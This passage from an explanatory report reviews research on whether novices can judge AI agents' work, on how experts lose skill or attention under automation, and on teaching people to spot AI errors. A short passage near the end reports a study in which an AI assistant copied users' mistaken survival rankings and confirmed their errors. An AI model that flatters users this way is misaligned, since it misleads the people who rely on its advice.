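Management consultants showed a similar pattern in an experiment that Harvard Business School released in 2023 and that appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in March 2026 (Harvard Business School, *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust*, 2026). On 18 realistic tasks that suited the AI, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more tasks than a control group, worked 25.1% faster and produced results more than 40% higher in quality. Consultants with below-average skill improved on their own scores by 43%, and those above average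 by 17%. Some of that difference may be regression to the mean, because people who score badly on one test tend to score closer to the average on the next.

The study also included one task chosen to be beyond the AI's abilities. On that task, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it. This is an average for all the consultants, so it does not show whether the drop was larger for the weaker ones.

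Both studies used models that are now several generations old, in tools that helped people do the work instead of doing all of it. Newer studies are less consistent. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that AI improved how workers dealt with customers but not how often they resolved the underlying problem. Customers may therefore feel better served even though their problems are solved no more often. AI also disrupted the work of the top performers.

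In the graduate data-science course that Ma and colleagues studied, technically experienced students kept their lead over novices when using AI, given enough time. Logs of more than 7,000 actions suggest why. The experienced students wrote clearer prompts and asked the AI to improve their plans, for example by suggesting a better chart, while the novices mostly used it to get past an immediate obstacle, such as an error message. However, the experienced students could have kept their lead without gaining more from AI than the novices did.

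Ma and colleagues also describe earlier studies with conflicting results. In one, experts building computer simulations could benefit more than novices because they were better at dividing up the task and evaluating the AI's output. Others found that less experienced developers gained more, and one found that AI hindered experts. This may be because novices gain more when the AI offers one small suggestion at a time, while experts gain more when the user has to define a task and judge the whole result. Delegating to an agent is closer to the second case, so the customer support figures may overstate how much novices gain from agents.

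### Gain and risk in the same readers

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. It can quickly become fatal, and a small one may appear on an X-ray only as a very thin line. According to *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, junior doctors both gain the most from using AI and face the most risk from it.

The evidence for the gain comes from a separate experiment. Ho, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, had 18 people read 125 chest X-rays, first without AI and a month later with it. They scored each group by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a reader finds a randomly chosen X-ray with a pneumothorax more suspicious than one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect reading gives 1.

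| Readers (three in each group) | AUC without AI | AUC with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board-certified radiologists | 0.908 | 0.933 | 0.025 |
| Senior radiology residents | 0.850 | 0.889 | 0.039 |
| Senior radiographers | 0.840 | 0.879 | 0.039 |
| Junior radiology residents | 0.777 | 0.864 | 0.087 |
| Recent medical graduates in training | 0.711 | 0.832 | 0.121 |
| Junior radiographers | 0.607 | 0.837 | 0.230 |

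The weaker a group was without AI, the more it gained. The software alone scored 0.965, higher than any group using it. The junior radiographers could have reached that score by copying the software's ratings, so their improvement is not evidence that they could check the software's output. Some of them still insisted that a fold of skin was a pneumothorax after seeing it.

*Nonradiology Health Care Professionals Significantly Benefit From AI Assistance* reports a similar result. The combined AUC of readers from outside radiology rose from 0.846 to 0.974, almost exactly the software's score of 0.971. The radiologists' AUC rose from 0.973 to 0.990, an increase that could be due to chance. Readers who start near the top of the scale have little room to improve, so some of the novices' larger gain comes from how researchers measure it.

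Studies of other conditions give weaker support. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of AI for finding lung nodules, found that catch rates rose by 17.4 percentage points for junior readers and 11 for senior ones. It warns against concluding that juniors benefit more, because only one study measured senior readers and the studies defined "junior" differently.

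The pneumothorax paper's own data don't show a larger gain for beginners either. In the study, 231 doctors in Türkiye judged 20 chest X-rays before and after seeing the AI's marks. General practitioners caught 49.9% of the subtle cases before and 79.7% after, while emergency specialists caught 62.6% before and 92.1% after. Both groups gained about 30 points.

Every AI output in that study was correct, so the study could not measure the risk of following wrong ones. The researchers' evidence for that risk is the mammography experiment, in which inexperienced radiologists were most likely to follow wrong suggestions. Their argument therefore combines gains in one group of readers with losses in another group, who were looking at a different part of the body with a different tool. Another problem is that 30.2% of the pairs of answers in the survey contradicted each other.

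The doctors could also check the AI's marks without relying on their own skill. A general practitioner who couldn't tell whether a mark was right could order a CT scan to settle the question. The study counted a case as caught if the doctor had recognised it or ordered a scan after seeing the AI's mark. A person reviewing an agent's market analysis usually has no equivalent test.

### Marketing staff who judged an AI's analysis

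Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, studied people who knew the subject of an AI's analysis but not its method. The ten participants worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional experience of programming or data science. The AI, Llama 3.1, had analysed 27 weeks of sales and advertising data for a fictional television company. Each participant read plain-language descriptions of eight analyses and listed the analyses' shortcomings. The researchers had checked that the descriptions matched the code.

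The participants had good reason to check the AI's work carefully. A highlighted note on each task warned that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best performers would earn a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay. Participants also had to restate the AI's method in their own words, which made skimming harder.

They still did not find flaws consistently, and each of the ten missed some that could have led to bad decisions. One task was to estimate how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI had tried only $1,000. Five of the ten noticed. In another, the AI explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays. Most participants missed this, although seasonal demand is a basic part of marketing.

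The holiday example fits poorly with a simple version of the paradox, because it did not require skill in data analysis. The participants had the relevant domain expertise but failed to apply it to an unfamiliar kind of document, which Virk and Liu consider the main difficulty. They were also more likely to object to something wrong on the page than to something missing, and nobody suggested the extra variables that the AI should have added to its sales forecast. Some objections were mistaken. One manager thought a model should have more data for testing than for training, the reverse of normal practice.

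In a second survey, 18 similar people read analyses that the researchers had divided into clear steps. Eight of nine noticed that the AI had tried only one price, but only four of nine did when the page also listed alternative methods for each step, perhaps because the technical detail distracted them. On four other tasks, the people who saw alternatives found the most flaws. The samples were too small to show which layout works best. Neither experience nor time spent on a task explained why some participants did better.

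Virk and Liu had no comparison group of data analysts, so their study does not show how much expertise would have helped. Experts can miss serious errors too. In the hiring exercise from *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, four experts built models with a label leak and none noticed. The marketing staff's catch rates may overstate how many errors they would catch at work, where people rarely receive a bonus for finding errors or a warning that errors are there. Of the 26 marketing and sales professionals Virk and Liu asked, 18 said they used tools like ChatGPT to analyse data daily or weekly.

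### How often people work outside their own field

The paradox would matter less if people mostly used AI for work they already knew. *Work at the Frontier*, an OpenAI report (Chin and Richmond, 2026), examined whether they do, using a random sample of more than 800,000 work messages that people in the United States sent to ChatGPT. A model matched each message to a task, and the researchers compared the task with the sender's stated occupation.

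In the study, 61.5% of messages were about general work, such as writing emails, 21.8% were about tasks from the sender's own occupation, and 16.8% were about tasks from another occupation. Leaving out general work raises the last share to 43.5%, so "nearly half" describes only occupation-specific messages. Among those messages, the share about another occupation's tasks was 77% for customer service staff, 75% for designers and 69% for human resources staff.

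Two of the most common borrowed tasks were calculating financial figures and fixing problems with computer applications. People can usually check a fix by seeing whether the application works, but a wrong financial figure can look just like a right one.

These figures don't measure how often novices delegate work they cannot check. A designer who writes advertising copy may have done so for years, even if it is officially listed as a marketer's task. A single message may be a passing question. Chin and Richmond could not see how good the answers were, whether anyone used them, or whether a specialist reviewed them. They conclude that people may need training to evaluate the results if they keep taking on such tasks.

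### A simple model of the trade-off

The value of delegating a task depends on the time it saves, the time spent checking, and the harm from errors that get through:

net value = p·g − (1 − p)(1 − c)·L − k

Here p is the chance that the agent's work is right, g is the minutes saved when it is, c is the catch rate, L is the minutes lost to a missed error, and k is the minutes spent checking. If a missed error takes five hours to fix, L is 300. The first term is the expected saving. The second is the chance that the work is wrong and the reviewer misses it, multiplied by L.

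Suppose, for illustration, that the agent is right 90% of the time. A novice would save an hour but only glances at the result and catches one error in five. An expert would save 20 minutes, spends five minutes checking, and catches nine errors in ten.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Expected saving, p·g | 54 | 18 |
| Chance of a missed error, (1 − p)(1 − c) | 8% | 1% |
| Checking time, k | 0 | 5 |
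| Net value if a missed error costs 300 minutes | 30 | 10 |
| Net value if a missed error costs 800 minutes | −10 | 5 |

When a missed error wastes little time, the novice gains three times as much from the agent as the expert, even though she misses eight times as many errors. Their gains are equal when each missed error wastes about 586 minutes, or nearly ten hours. The novice is better off without the agent once a missed error wastes more than 675 minutes, and the expert once it wastes more than 1,300.

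The point where they are level depends heavily on the agent's accuracy. If the agent is right 70% of the time, the novice falls behind once a missed error wastes about 157 minutes. If it is right 99% of the time, the threshold rises to about 6,400 minutes, or more than 100 hours. Better agents therefore increase the range of work that novices can sensibly delegate, but tasks where a mistake has serious consequences remain dangerous. This assumes that catch rates stay the same, although reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer.

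The formula also leaves out false alarms. A reviewer who rejects sound work loses the time that work would have saved, which is 60 minutes for the novice and 20 for the expert. A novice who rejects a lot of sound work could therefore lose most of her gain without catching many errors.

An organisation can have a novice delegate the task and an expert review the result. Suppose the review takes 30 minutes, because the expert did not write the request, and catches 90% of errors. The net value is then 21 minutes if a missed error loses 300 minutes, and 16 minutes if it loses 800. The expert's review saves more time than it takes only when a missed error loses more than about 430 minutes. Below that, it is better to accept the novice's work without the expert's review.

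### Errors that come to light in use

One reply to the paradox is that many errors become obvious as soon as someone uses the result. A customer whose software still doesn't work will come back to the chat, and users will complain about a broken button on a website. In the model, this reduces the loss from a missed error, because people find it before it does much damage. If half the errors that the novice misses come to light in this way and take ten minutes each to fix, her net value at L = 800 rises from −10 to about 22.

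This is partly why the customer support results are so encouraging. The researchers counted problems that workers had resolved, so a bad suggestion that left the customer's problem unsolved would not have added to the gain. The consultants' extra task had a correct answer that the researchers knew, but in ordinary work a client might have acted on a wrong answer for months.

Some errors are never discovered. If the television company in Virk and Liu's study had set its price at $1,000, it could not have learned from its sales what it could have earned at $1,100. The novice would probably conclude that the analysis had worked and trust the next one more.

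### When the alternative is no work at all

The model measures a novice's gain as time saved, which assumes that she would otherwise have done the task herself, but often she would not have. Virk and Liu note that business staff without access to an analyst already make do with improvised analyses. If a proper analysis is worth 200 minutes to such a person, and a missed error loses her 800, her net gain is 116 minutes instead of −10.

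A manager who sets a price by guesswork will also sometimes guess badly, so an error in the agent's analysis costs her only the difference between the two outcomes. But a wrong analysis is sometimes worse than none. In one of Virk and Liu's tasks, the AI ignored the fact that each extra promotion tends to bring in fewer new sales than the last. A manager who believed it might spend far too much on promotions, while one with no analysis might have left the budget alone.

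Chin and Richmond found some evidence that people turn to AI when they have no specialist to ask. Among users who sent a typical number of messages, 18.9% of messages from the smallest workplace accounts (two to five users) were about another occupation's tasks, compared with 16.3% of those from accounts with more than 100 users. The gap is small, and the heaviest users showed no steady pattern.

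The reply is strongest where someone has to decide immediately. On a night shift in a Turkish emergency department, a general practitioner may be the only person available to read a chest X-ray. The relevant comparison is then between that doctor with and without AI, even if a radiologist would do better than either. A marketing manager with an AI forecast can usually wait for someone who understands forecasts to check it.

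## Do people who stop doing a task lose the ability to judge it?

A novice who delegates a task needs an expert to check the result, but experts increasingly delegate their own work too. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied industrial plant operators, described why this is a problem. Engineers automate a process partly because they think people are unreliable, then leave people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Operators who no longer run the process lose practice, yet they have to step in when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation.

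Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to monitor an automated plant had usually run it by hand for years, and that later generations would not have this experience. If she is right, an organisation may not see the damage until its older staff retire.

*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar worry among staff at the company, which makes the Claude models. Using Claude well requires supervising it, which takes coding skills that may fade as Claude writes more of the code. Anthropic calls this the paradox of supervision. In August 2025, the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They used Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. One engineer worried more about being unable to use AI safely than about being unable to write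 code.

These are opinions from staff who were not anonymous, and Anthropic did not test anyone's skills. The paradox also assumes that judging code depends on practice in writing it, which people who see checking as a separate skill would dispute. Many studies of lost skills measure only whether people can still do a task, which is weak evidence about whether they can still judge it.

### Three ways to become a worse reviewer

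People who hand work to AI could start missing more errors because they have lost a skill or never formed it. They can also keep the skill but get into the habit of rarely using it because the AI is usually right.

These causes are hard to tell apart in ordinary work. The catch rates below are invented to show what a test would need to measure.

| | Before using AI, told to look for errors | A year later, told to look for errors | A year later, in ordinary review |
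|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who has lost skill | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Expert who has stopped looking | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Learner whose skill never formed | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Both experts catch half the errors in ordinary review, and their results differ only when they know there are errors to find. The learner's scores do not fall, so the loss shows only when they are compared with those of a learner who practised, who might have reached 50% by then. Telling people to look harder would help only the expert who has stopped looking.

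### Developers learning a new library

The best evidence on skills that never form comes from a randomised trial. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to build two features with Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several jobs at once. All had used Python at least weekly for over a year, but none knew Trio. One group had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the full solution on request, while the other coded by hand. Both had 35 minutes, then took a quiz without AI.

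According to Anthropic's summary of the trial, the AI group scored 50% on average and the other group 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The score gap was largest on the debugging questions, which tested whether people could find and explain an error in code.

This quiz comes closer to measuring judgement than most tests of lost skill. Shen and Tamkin focused it on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts because they thought these skills mattered most for overseeing code written by AI. The group without AI made more errors during the task, including errors about ideas the quiz covered, and had to fix them alone. The researchers think this is probably how that group learned to debug. If so, doing the task taught people to judge it, at least while they were beginners.

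Some ways of using AI did much less harm than others. The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted 24 people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
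| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. Those who had the AI handle their errors did worst, probably because they missed the practice that the debugging questions tested. They also took the longest.

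The two people with the highest scores let the AI write the code, much as someone does with an agent, then asked about it until they understood it. Two people are too few to recommend a method. The researchers also used the scores to decide which ways of using AI were good or bad, and more curious developers may both ask more questions and learn more. Anthropic does not claim that the way people used the AI caused the difference in scores.

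The quiz also came straight after the task, so the trial doesn't show whether the 17-point gap would close after another day of using Trio or widen if people learned every new library this way. The trial had no group that learned with help from a human colleague, who might also have given away too many answers.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for practising competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. The researchers looked for signs of AI use, such as solving more problems on the first attempt and making fewer quick retries. They compared these records with entry lists for two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results fit the explanation that the qualifying rounds admitted people who used AI alongside practice and excluded those who used it to replace practice. However, programmers also solve more problems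 on the first attempt as they improve, and the contests test writing programs more than judging them.

Accounts of how junior developers learn with AI are mixed. Most of the juniors interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said that learning with AI was shallower than learning through reading and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, they no longer asked senior colleagues how to build something, although they still asked about business rules and the overall design. A senior engineer at Anthropic also said that juniors asked fewer questions, but thought the juniors were getting better answers and learning faster.

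*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) is more hopeful. In this survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, about 37% described doing work they couldn't do before AI, and developers reported learning new skills from it. The paper argues that developers' judgement can improve as AI becomes more capable, as long as they keep checking its work. But people can feel they are learning and still be unable to find an error, so these accounts don't show how well anyone would review an agent's work.

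### Endoscopists before and after AI

To show skill loss, researchers need to study people who already had the skill. In a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez found only one study that directly measured how well doctors performed without AI after they had used it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) ran that study at four endoscopy centres in Poland.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI detection software. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

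The doctors were looking for growths themselves, and the study did not test how well they judged the software's marks. Their task still resembles reviewing, because they had to notice something wrong in an image that mostly looked normal. The detection rate does not measure what share of adenomas they caught, because nobody knows how many they missed.

Suppose 40% of patients had an adenoma in both periods. Then the doctors caught 71% of these cases before and 56% after. But the results would be the same if the doctors had kept catching 71% and the share of patients with an adenoma had fallen from 40% to about 32%.

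Sánchez says the study can't rule out other explanations, including a change in the patients, seasonal variation and other trends over time. The association with AI remained after adjustment for other factors, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. Sánchez also says the result does not show whether the doctors lost ability or changed their behaviour.

Three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose much skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software's marks and searched less actively when it was off. That would be closer to a habit than a loss of skill, but patients would be no better off.

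### Seven years of correct reports

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. From 2008, the firm used specialised software to calculate how much value its clients' buildings, vehicles and machines lost each year and to prepare the tax reports. In 2015, the firm moved to a general accounting system that could not do this. Starting in late 2016, the researchers interviewed 13 of the firm's accountants and managers.

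The work is difficult because accounting rules and tax rules often allow different amounts of depreciation. For example, a client's accounts might reduce the value of a €10,000 machine by €1,000 a year, while the tax rules allow €2,500. After three years, the machine is worth €7,000 in the accounts and €2,500 for tax, and an accountant has to track the €4,500 difference.

The old software had entered the differences automatically. Some months after the firm replaced it, clients and the tax agency started asking about balance sheets that did not match. Nobody had entered the differences, and one accountant said they had not known that the software did this or that anyone needed to. The firm had to ask the software's maker to trace the errors.

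The accountants sent out faulty balance sheets without noticing, so they had lost some ability to judge the work as well as to do it. The error was an omission, the kind that experience in doing a task should help most in catching.

All three processes seem to have contributed. One accountant, who had been with the firm for 15 years and had known the task well, was unsure how to do it once the software was gone. Two others, who had joined around the time the software arrived, knew the standard cases but had little reason to learn the harder ones. The accountants had also stopped checking the software's reports before sending them to the tax agency, and when the agency asked questions, one of them copied the answers that the software suggested. They rarely used the software's function for explaining its calculations.

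Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a loop in which people who relied on the software became complacent and paid less attention, and their skills then faded until the task felt too hard to do without it. The firm's managers became complacent too. They relied on one employee to keep the others' knowledge up to date, and that person left soon after the change of system. For seven years, the managers saw no sign of a problem because the reports were correct.

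The researchers studied a single firm and relied on people's memories instead of testing their skills. Still, the case shows how an organisation can lose its ability to judge a machine's work without any drop in the quality of that work.

### What airline pilots kept

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots who had used automation for years and had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average. The pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off.

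The pilots had mostly kept the hand-eye skills of reading the instruments and working the controls. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with the autopilot and its guidance display both off. Yet the pilots left their assigned course only once in 48 attempts at flying an arrival this way. They missed the assigned speed 15% of the time, compared with 8% on autopilot, and the assigned altitude 10% of the time, compared with 2%, but these differences could be due to chance.

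Cognitive skills, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display and deciding what to do next, had lasted less well. None of the pilots still practised navigating with the older system of radio beacons. When they had to use it, they missed the assigned altitude in 5 of 32 cases, by an average of about 4,700 feet. Those who missed it while flying the arrival without the autopilot or guidance display did so by an average of about 730 feet.

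Casner and colleagues also tested judgement. Without telling the pilots, they disabled the system that warns the crew about failed instruments. They then made the pilot's own heading indicator, and later the altimeter, give false readings while the other instruments in the cockpit still worked. A third failure made every airspeed reading wrong. To notice these failures, a pilot had to doubt a plausible number and compare it with something else, as a reviewer does with an agent's report. Recognising failures was one of the cognitive tasks on which the pilots had more frequent and more serious problems.

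This suggests that people may lose judgement sooner than practical skill. A 1971 study found a similar pattern in pilots who had not flown for four months: their cognitive skills had declined significantly, but their hand-eye skills had held up well. Most of the work that people give to AI agents is cognitive, so the durability of hand-eye skills offers little reassurance to an analyst or a lawyer.

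The evidence for skill loss is indirect, though, because Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once and did not know how well the same pilots would have done before they used so much automation.

Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time on autopilot, compared with 7% when they flew without the autopilot or guidance display. How often their minds wandered while automation was on was associated with their performance on the cognitive tasks. The researchers conclude that keeping these skills may depend on staying actively engaged in supervising the automation.

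If they are right, careful supervision is a form of practice, and a reviewer who follows an agent's reasoning closely might keep her judgement without doing the task herself. But the causation could run the other way, because pilots whose skills have faded may find less to think about while watching the automation.

### When people stop looking

Nicolas Spatola's experiments measured people's judgement more directly. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared chatbots that gave people instructions, answers or both. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), his summary for policymakers, reports that people relied more on AI over time when it was designed for immediate efficiency, especially when it gave direct answers. This reliance made them less able to detect even obvious errors when the AI later gave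 wrong guidance.

People who rely more on the AI and miss obvious errors probably have a habit of not looking closely, since spotting such errors should not take much practice. However, some people may be less careful, and so rely more on the AI and miss more errors. The experimenter can randomly assign the type of help but not how much each person relies on it, so this explanation is hard to rule out.

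In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave some of the recruiters AI recommendations, randomly varying the quality of the AI. Recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI. They also put in less effort, spent less time and were more likely to accept the AI's choice automatically. The effect came mostly from the more experienced recruiters.

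Recruiters were assigned an AI at random, so the two groups should have been about equally skilled. Those with the better AI used their skill at judging résumés less, but the skill itself had probably not declined. For experienced reviewers, reduced use of their skill could be a more immediate problem than losing it, because it can begin on the first day with a good tool.

The habit may also lead to skill loss, since a reviewer who stops looking no longer practises. The accounting firm's history fits this order. People there first trusted the reports, then stopped reading them closely, and eventually could not tell that something was missing.

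### Skills that nobody needs any more

Some engineers Anthropic interviewed were not worried about losing skills. One said their software engineering skills were certainly fading, but that they no longer needed them and could get them back if necessary. Another compared the change to earlier ones, when new programming languages began to handle details that programmers used to manage by hand. Outside programming, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the examples of typing, which replaced handwriting, and automatic gearboxes, which made changing gear by hand unnecessary.

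Losing a skill does little harm when nobody needs to judge the result any more. Most programmers do not check how a programming language manages memory, because the language follows fixed rules and rarely gets it wrong. An agent that turns a request in plain English into a program has to guess whatever the request left open, so someone still has to check its guesses. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues argue that losing a skill is harmful when people are still responsible for work that they no longer understand well enough to correct.

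Reviewing a task may also require a narrower skill than doing it. To review the software's reports, the accountants had to know that the two sets of rules give different values and that someone must keep track of the difference, but they did not have to be quick at calculating each machine's value by hand. A company could reasonably let speed at hand calculation fade if it found a way to keep the knowledge of the rules.

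In medicine, patients may be better off overall while AI software is running, even if doctors become six points worse without it. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 685 patients in which detection software raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. But the trial and the Polish study had different patients, so subtracting one result from the other would be wrong. The trial also does not show whether the benefit would last if the doctors' own skills declined. Weaker skills are a particular risk when the software is unavailable or overlooks a growth.

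Some evidence also suggests that lost skills can come back. At the accounting firm, the accountants' skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the old software had gone. They had taken compulsory training, worked through example cases and studied old client records that were still in the software. But they only started relearning the work after outsiders had found the errors, and they could ask colleagues who still understood it. Relearning would be harder in a firm where everyone had delegated the same task.

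### A study that would test the worry directly

None of these studies measured how well people judged an agent's work before and after a long period of delegating. A company introducing agents in stages could do this by randomizing the order in which its teams get them. Staff would take two tests without AI before the first agents arrive, then again six and twelve months later. In one test they would do the task themselves, and in the other they would review finished work, some of it with seeded errors, to measure their catch rate and false alarm rate.

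Some of the teams with agents could review the agent's work however they liked, while others followed its reasoning step by step. This would test whether close supervision preserves judgement, as the pilot study suggests. The company should include new recruits as well as experienced staff, because it can only tell whether recruits with agents have failed to develop a skill by comparing them with recruits who work by hand.

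The researchers would also need to distinguish people who can no longer spot errors from people who have stopped looking for them. In the formal test, everyone would know that some of the work was faulty. During normal work, the researchers would occasionally add an error without warning and correct it before it could do any harm.

The study would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point difference in catch rates, the size of the fall in the Polish detection rates. This assumes that changes in individual catch rates have a standard deviation of 15 points.

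If the people who delegated got worse at doing the task but reviewed it as well as before, the paradox of supervision would be mostly mistaken for that kind of work. If both abilities declined, and those who lost the most skill at doing the task also lost the most at reviewing it, Bainbridge's warning would apply to agents too. If they missed more errors only in normal work, the company's problem would be attention, because its staff could still find errors when they tried.

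Even a company that does not run an experiment could test its reviewers before it introduces agents. Without that earlier score, it will not know whether a poor result two years later is new. Sánchez suggests regular checks of what clinicians can do without AI, and Spatola wants public agencies to test whether staff can still detect failures after repeated use of AI.

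## Can non-experts be taught or equipped to catch errors?

A company whose staff can no longer judge an agent's work has to rebuild that ability or find something that checks the work for them. Anyone who uses an agent outside their own field faces the same choice. It might help to know where AI systems tend to go wrong, practise on planted errors, learn about the subject, or use a tool that looks for errors.

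Teaching non-experts and equipping them with tools probably help with different errors. For example, the volunteer treasurer of a small charity might have an agent prepare a budget for a grant application. The agent could cite a funding rule that doesn't exist, add up one column wrongly, and leave out the employer's pension contributions for a new employee.

| What the treasurer has | Invented rule | Wrong total | Missing pension contributions |
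|---|---|---|---|
| A list of common AI errors | Looks the rule up | Adds up the column again | Suspects a gap, but not this one |
| Practice on planted errors | Looks it up, if the practice included invented sources | Adds it up again, if the practice included wrong totals | Asks what is missing, if the practice included omissions |
| Knowledge of employing people | Probably accepts it | Probably accepts it | Notices quickly |
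| A checking tool | Gets a warning, if the tool can search the rules | Gets a warning | Gets a warning only if the tool covers this cost |

### Knowing where an AI system goes wrong

The easiest way to help people catch errors is to tell them what a model is bad at. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues grouped the questions on which a model did badly, had an AI describe each group, and taught people the descriptions. The lessons helped people classify images with an image-recognition model, but did not help them use GPT-3.5-turbo to answer questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*.

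One possibility was that the model's errors had no pattern worth teaching. To test this, they calculated two figures for each group of questions:

coverage = wrong answers in the group ÷ all the model's wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and 20 of those errors fall in a group of 60 questions. The group's coverage is 20% of all errors, and its error ratio is 20 wrong answers to 40 right ones, or 0.5. Stringham and colleagues treated a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model got at least a third of the group's questions wrong.

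Such groups existed. GPT-3.5-turbo reached the threshold in all the mathematics subjects of MMLU, and in two health subjects that contained 36.7% of its health errors. On 4,900 school mathematics problems, five groups reached it for GPT-3.5-turbo and contained 37.6% of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, only one group did, with 11.2% of the errors. A person who learned that one pattern and applied it perfectly would still have no warning of almost nine in ten of these errors. If other strong models are similar, a short list of weaknesses will become less useful as models improve.

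Poor descriptions better explain the 2023 result. Stringham and colleagues scored how closely automatic descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The 2023 method scored 3.25 at best, and descriptions that scored 3 often left out something important. Giving GPT-4o the wrong answers and asking what they had in common raised scores to nearly 4 for some models, and above 4 for the MMLU mathematics questions. People in the earlier experiment may have learned vague or misleading warnings.

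The choice of measure also mattered. Mozannar and colleagues had counted how many questions people answered correctly with the AI's help. But someone who has learned not to trust the AI on statistics will still get statistics questions wrong if she doesn't know the subject. Stringham and colleagues instead measured whether people could predict when the AI would fail.

The 20 participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Each said whether they would use the AI for each of 20 MMLU questions. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, the same ones as in 2023, and went through the questions again. Eighteen of the 20 predicted better the second time, and the average gain was large (0.88 standard deviations). People without graduate training in computer science gained 20 points, compared with 11 for those with it.

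The gains were very uneven across subjects.

| Subject of the question | Correct predictions before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Marketing | 50% | 67% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Nearly all the subjects where predictions improved were named in the descriptions. Where predictions got worse, people seem to have applied a description that did not clearly fit the question. A warning such as "the AI is weak at multi-step reasoning" can cause a false alarm before any work starts, by discouraging people from giving the AI tasks it does well.

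This evidence is encouraging but limited. Everyone saw the same questions twice, and no group repeated them without the lesson, so some of the gain may come from familiarity. In a pilot with paid online workers, only two of six seemed to understand the task, which suggests the lesson may be hard to deliver outside a laboratory. The participants also predicted failures without checking any answers for errors. They learned something about what to delegate, which would help the treasurer before she asks the agent for a budget but much less once she has it. Stringham and colleagues leave open what people should do when they know not to rely on the AI but cannot do the task themselves.

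*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) compared students who had attended a workshop on AI with students who had not. The workshop group accepted 51.5% of the vaguely worded prompts that the researchers suggested for a science task, compared with 79.2% for the other group. After accepting one, the workshop group asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other group. Both groups judged the AI's answers more accurately when the prompt was specific, and the difference was larger for the workshop group. This fits the paper's conclusion that the workshop improved judgement, but a larger gap between specific and vague prompts is not quite the same as better judgement overall.

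A reviewer can also introduce the errors herself. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people ranked items by their value for survival, discussed the ranking with an AI assistant, and then made a final decision. Their mistakes carried over into the assistant's advice, which made both the advice and the final rankings worse. Training people to write prompts made the assistant copy their wrong rankings less often, but did not stop their errors from spreading. If the treasurer tells an agent that she thinks the budget is complete and asks whether it agrees, the agent may confirm her mistake.

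### Practising on planted errors

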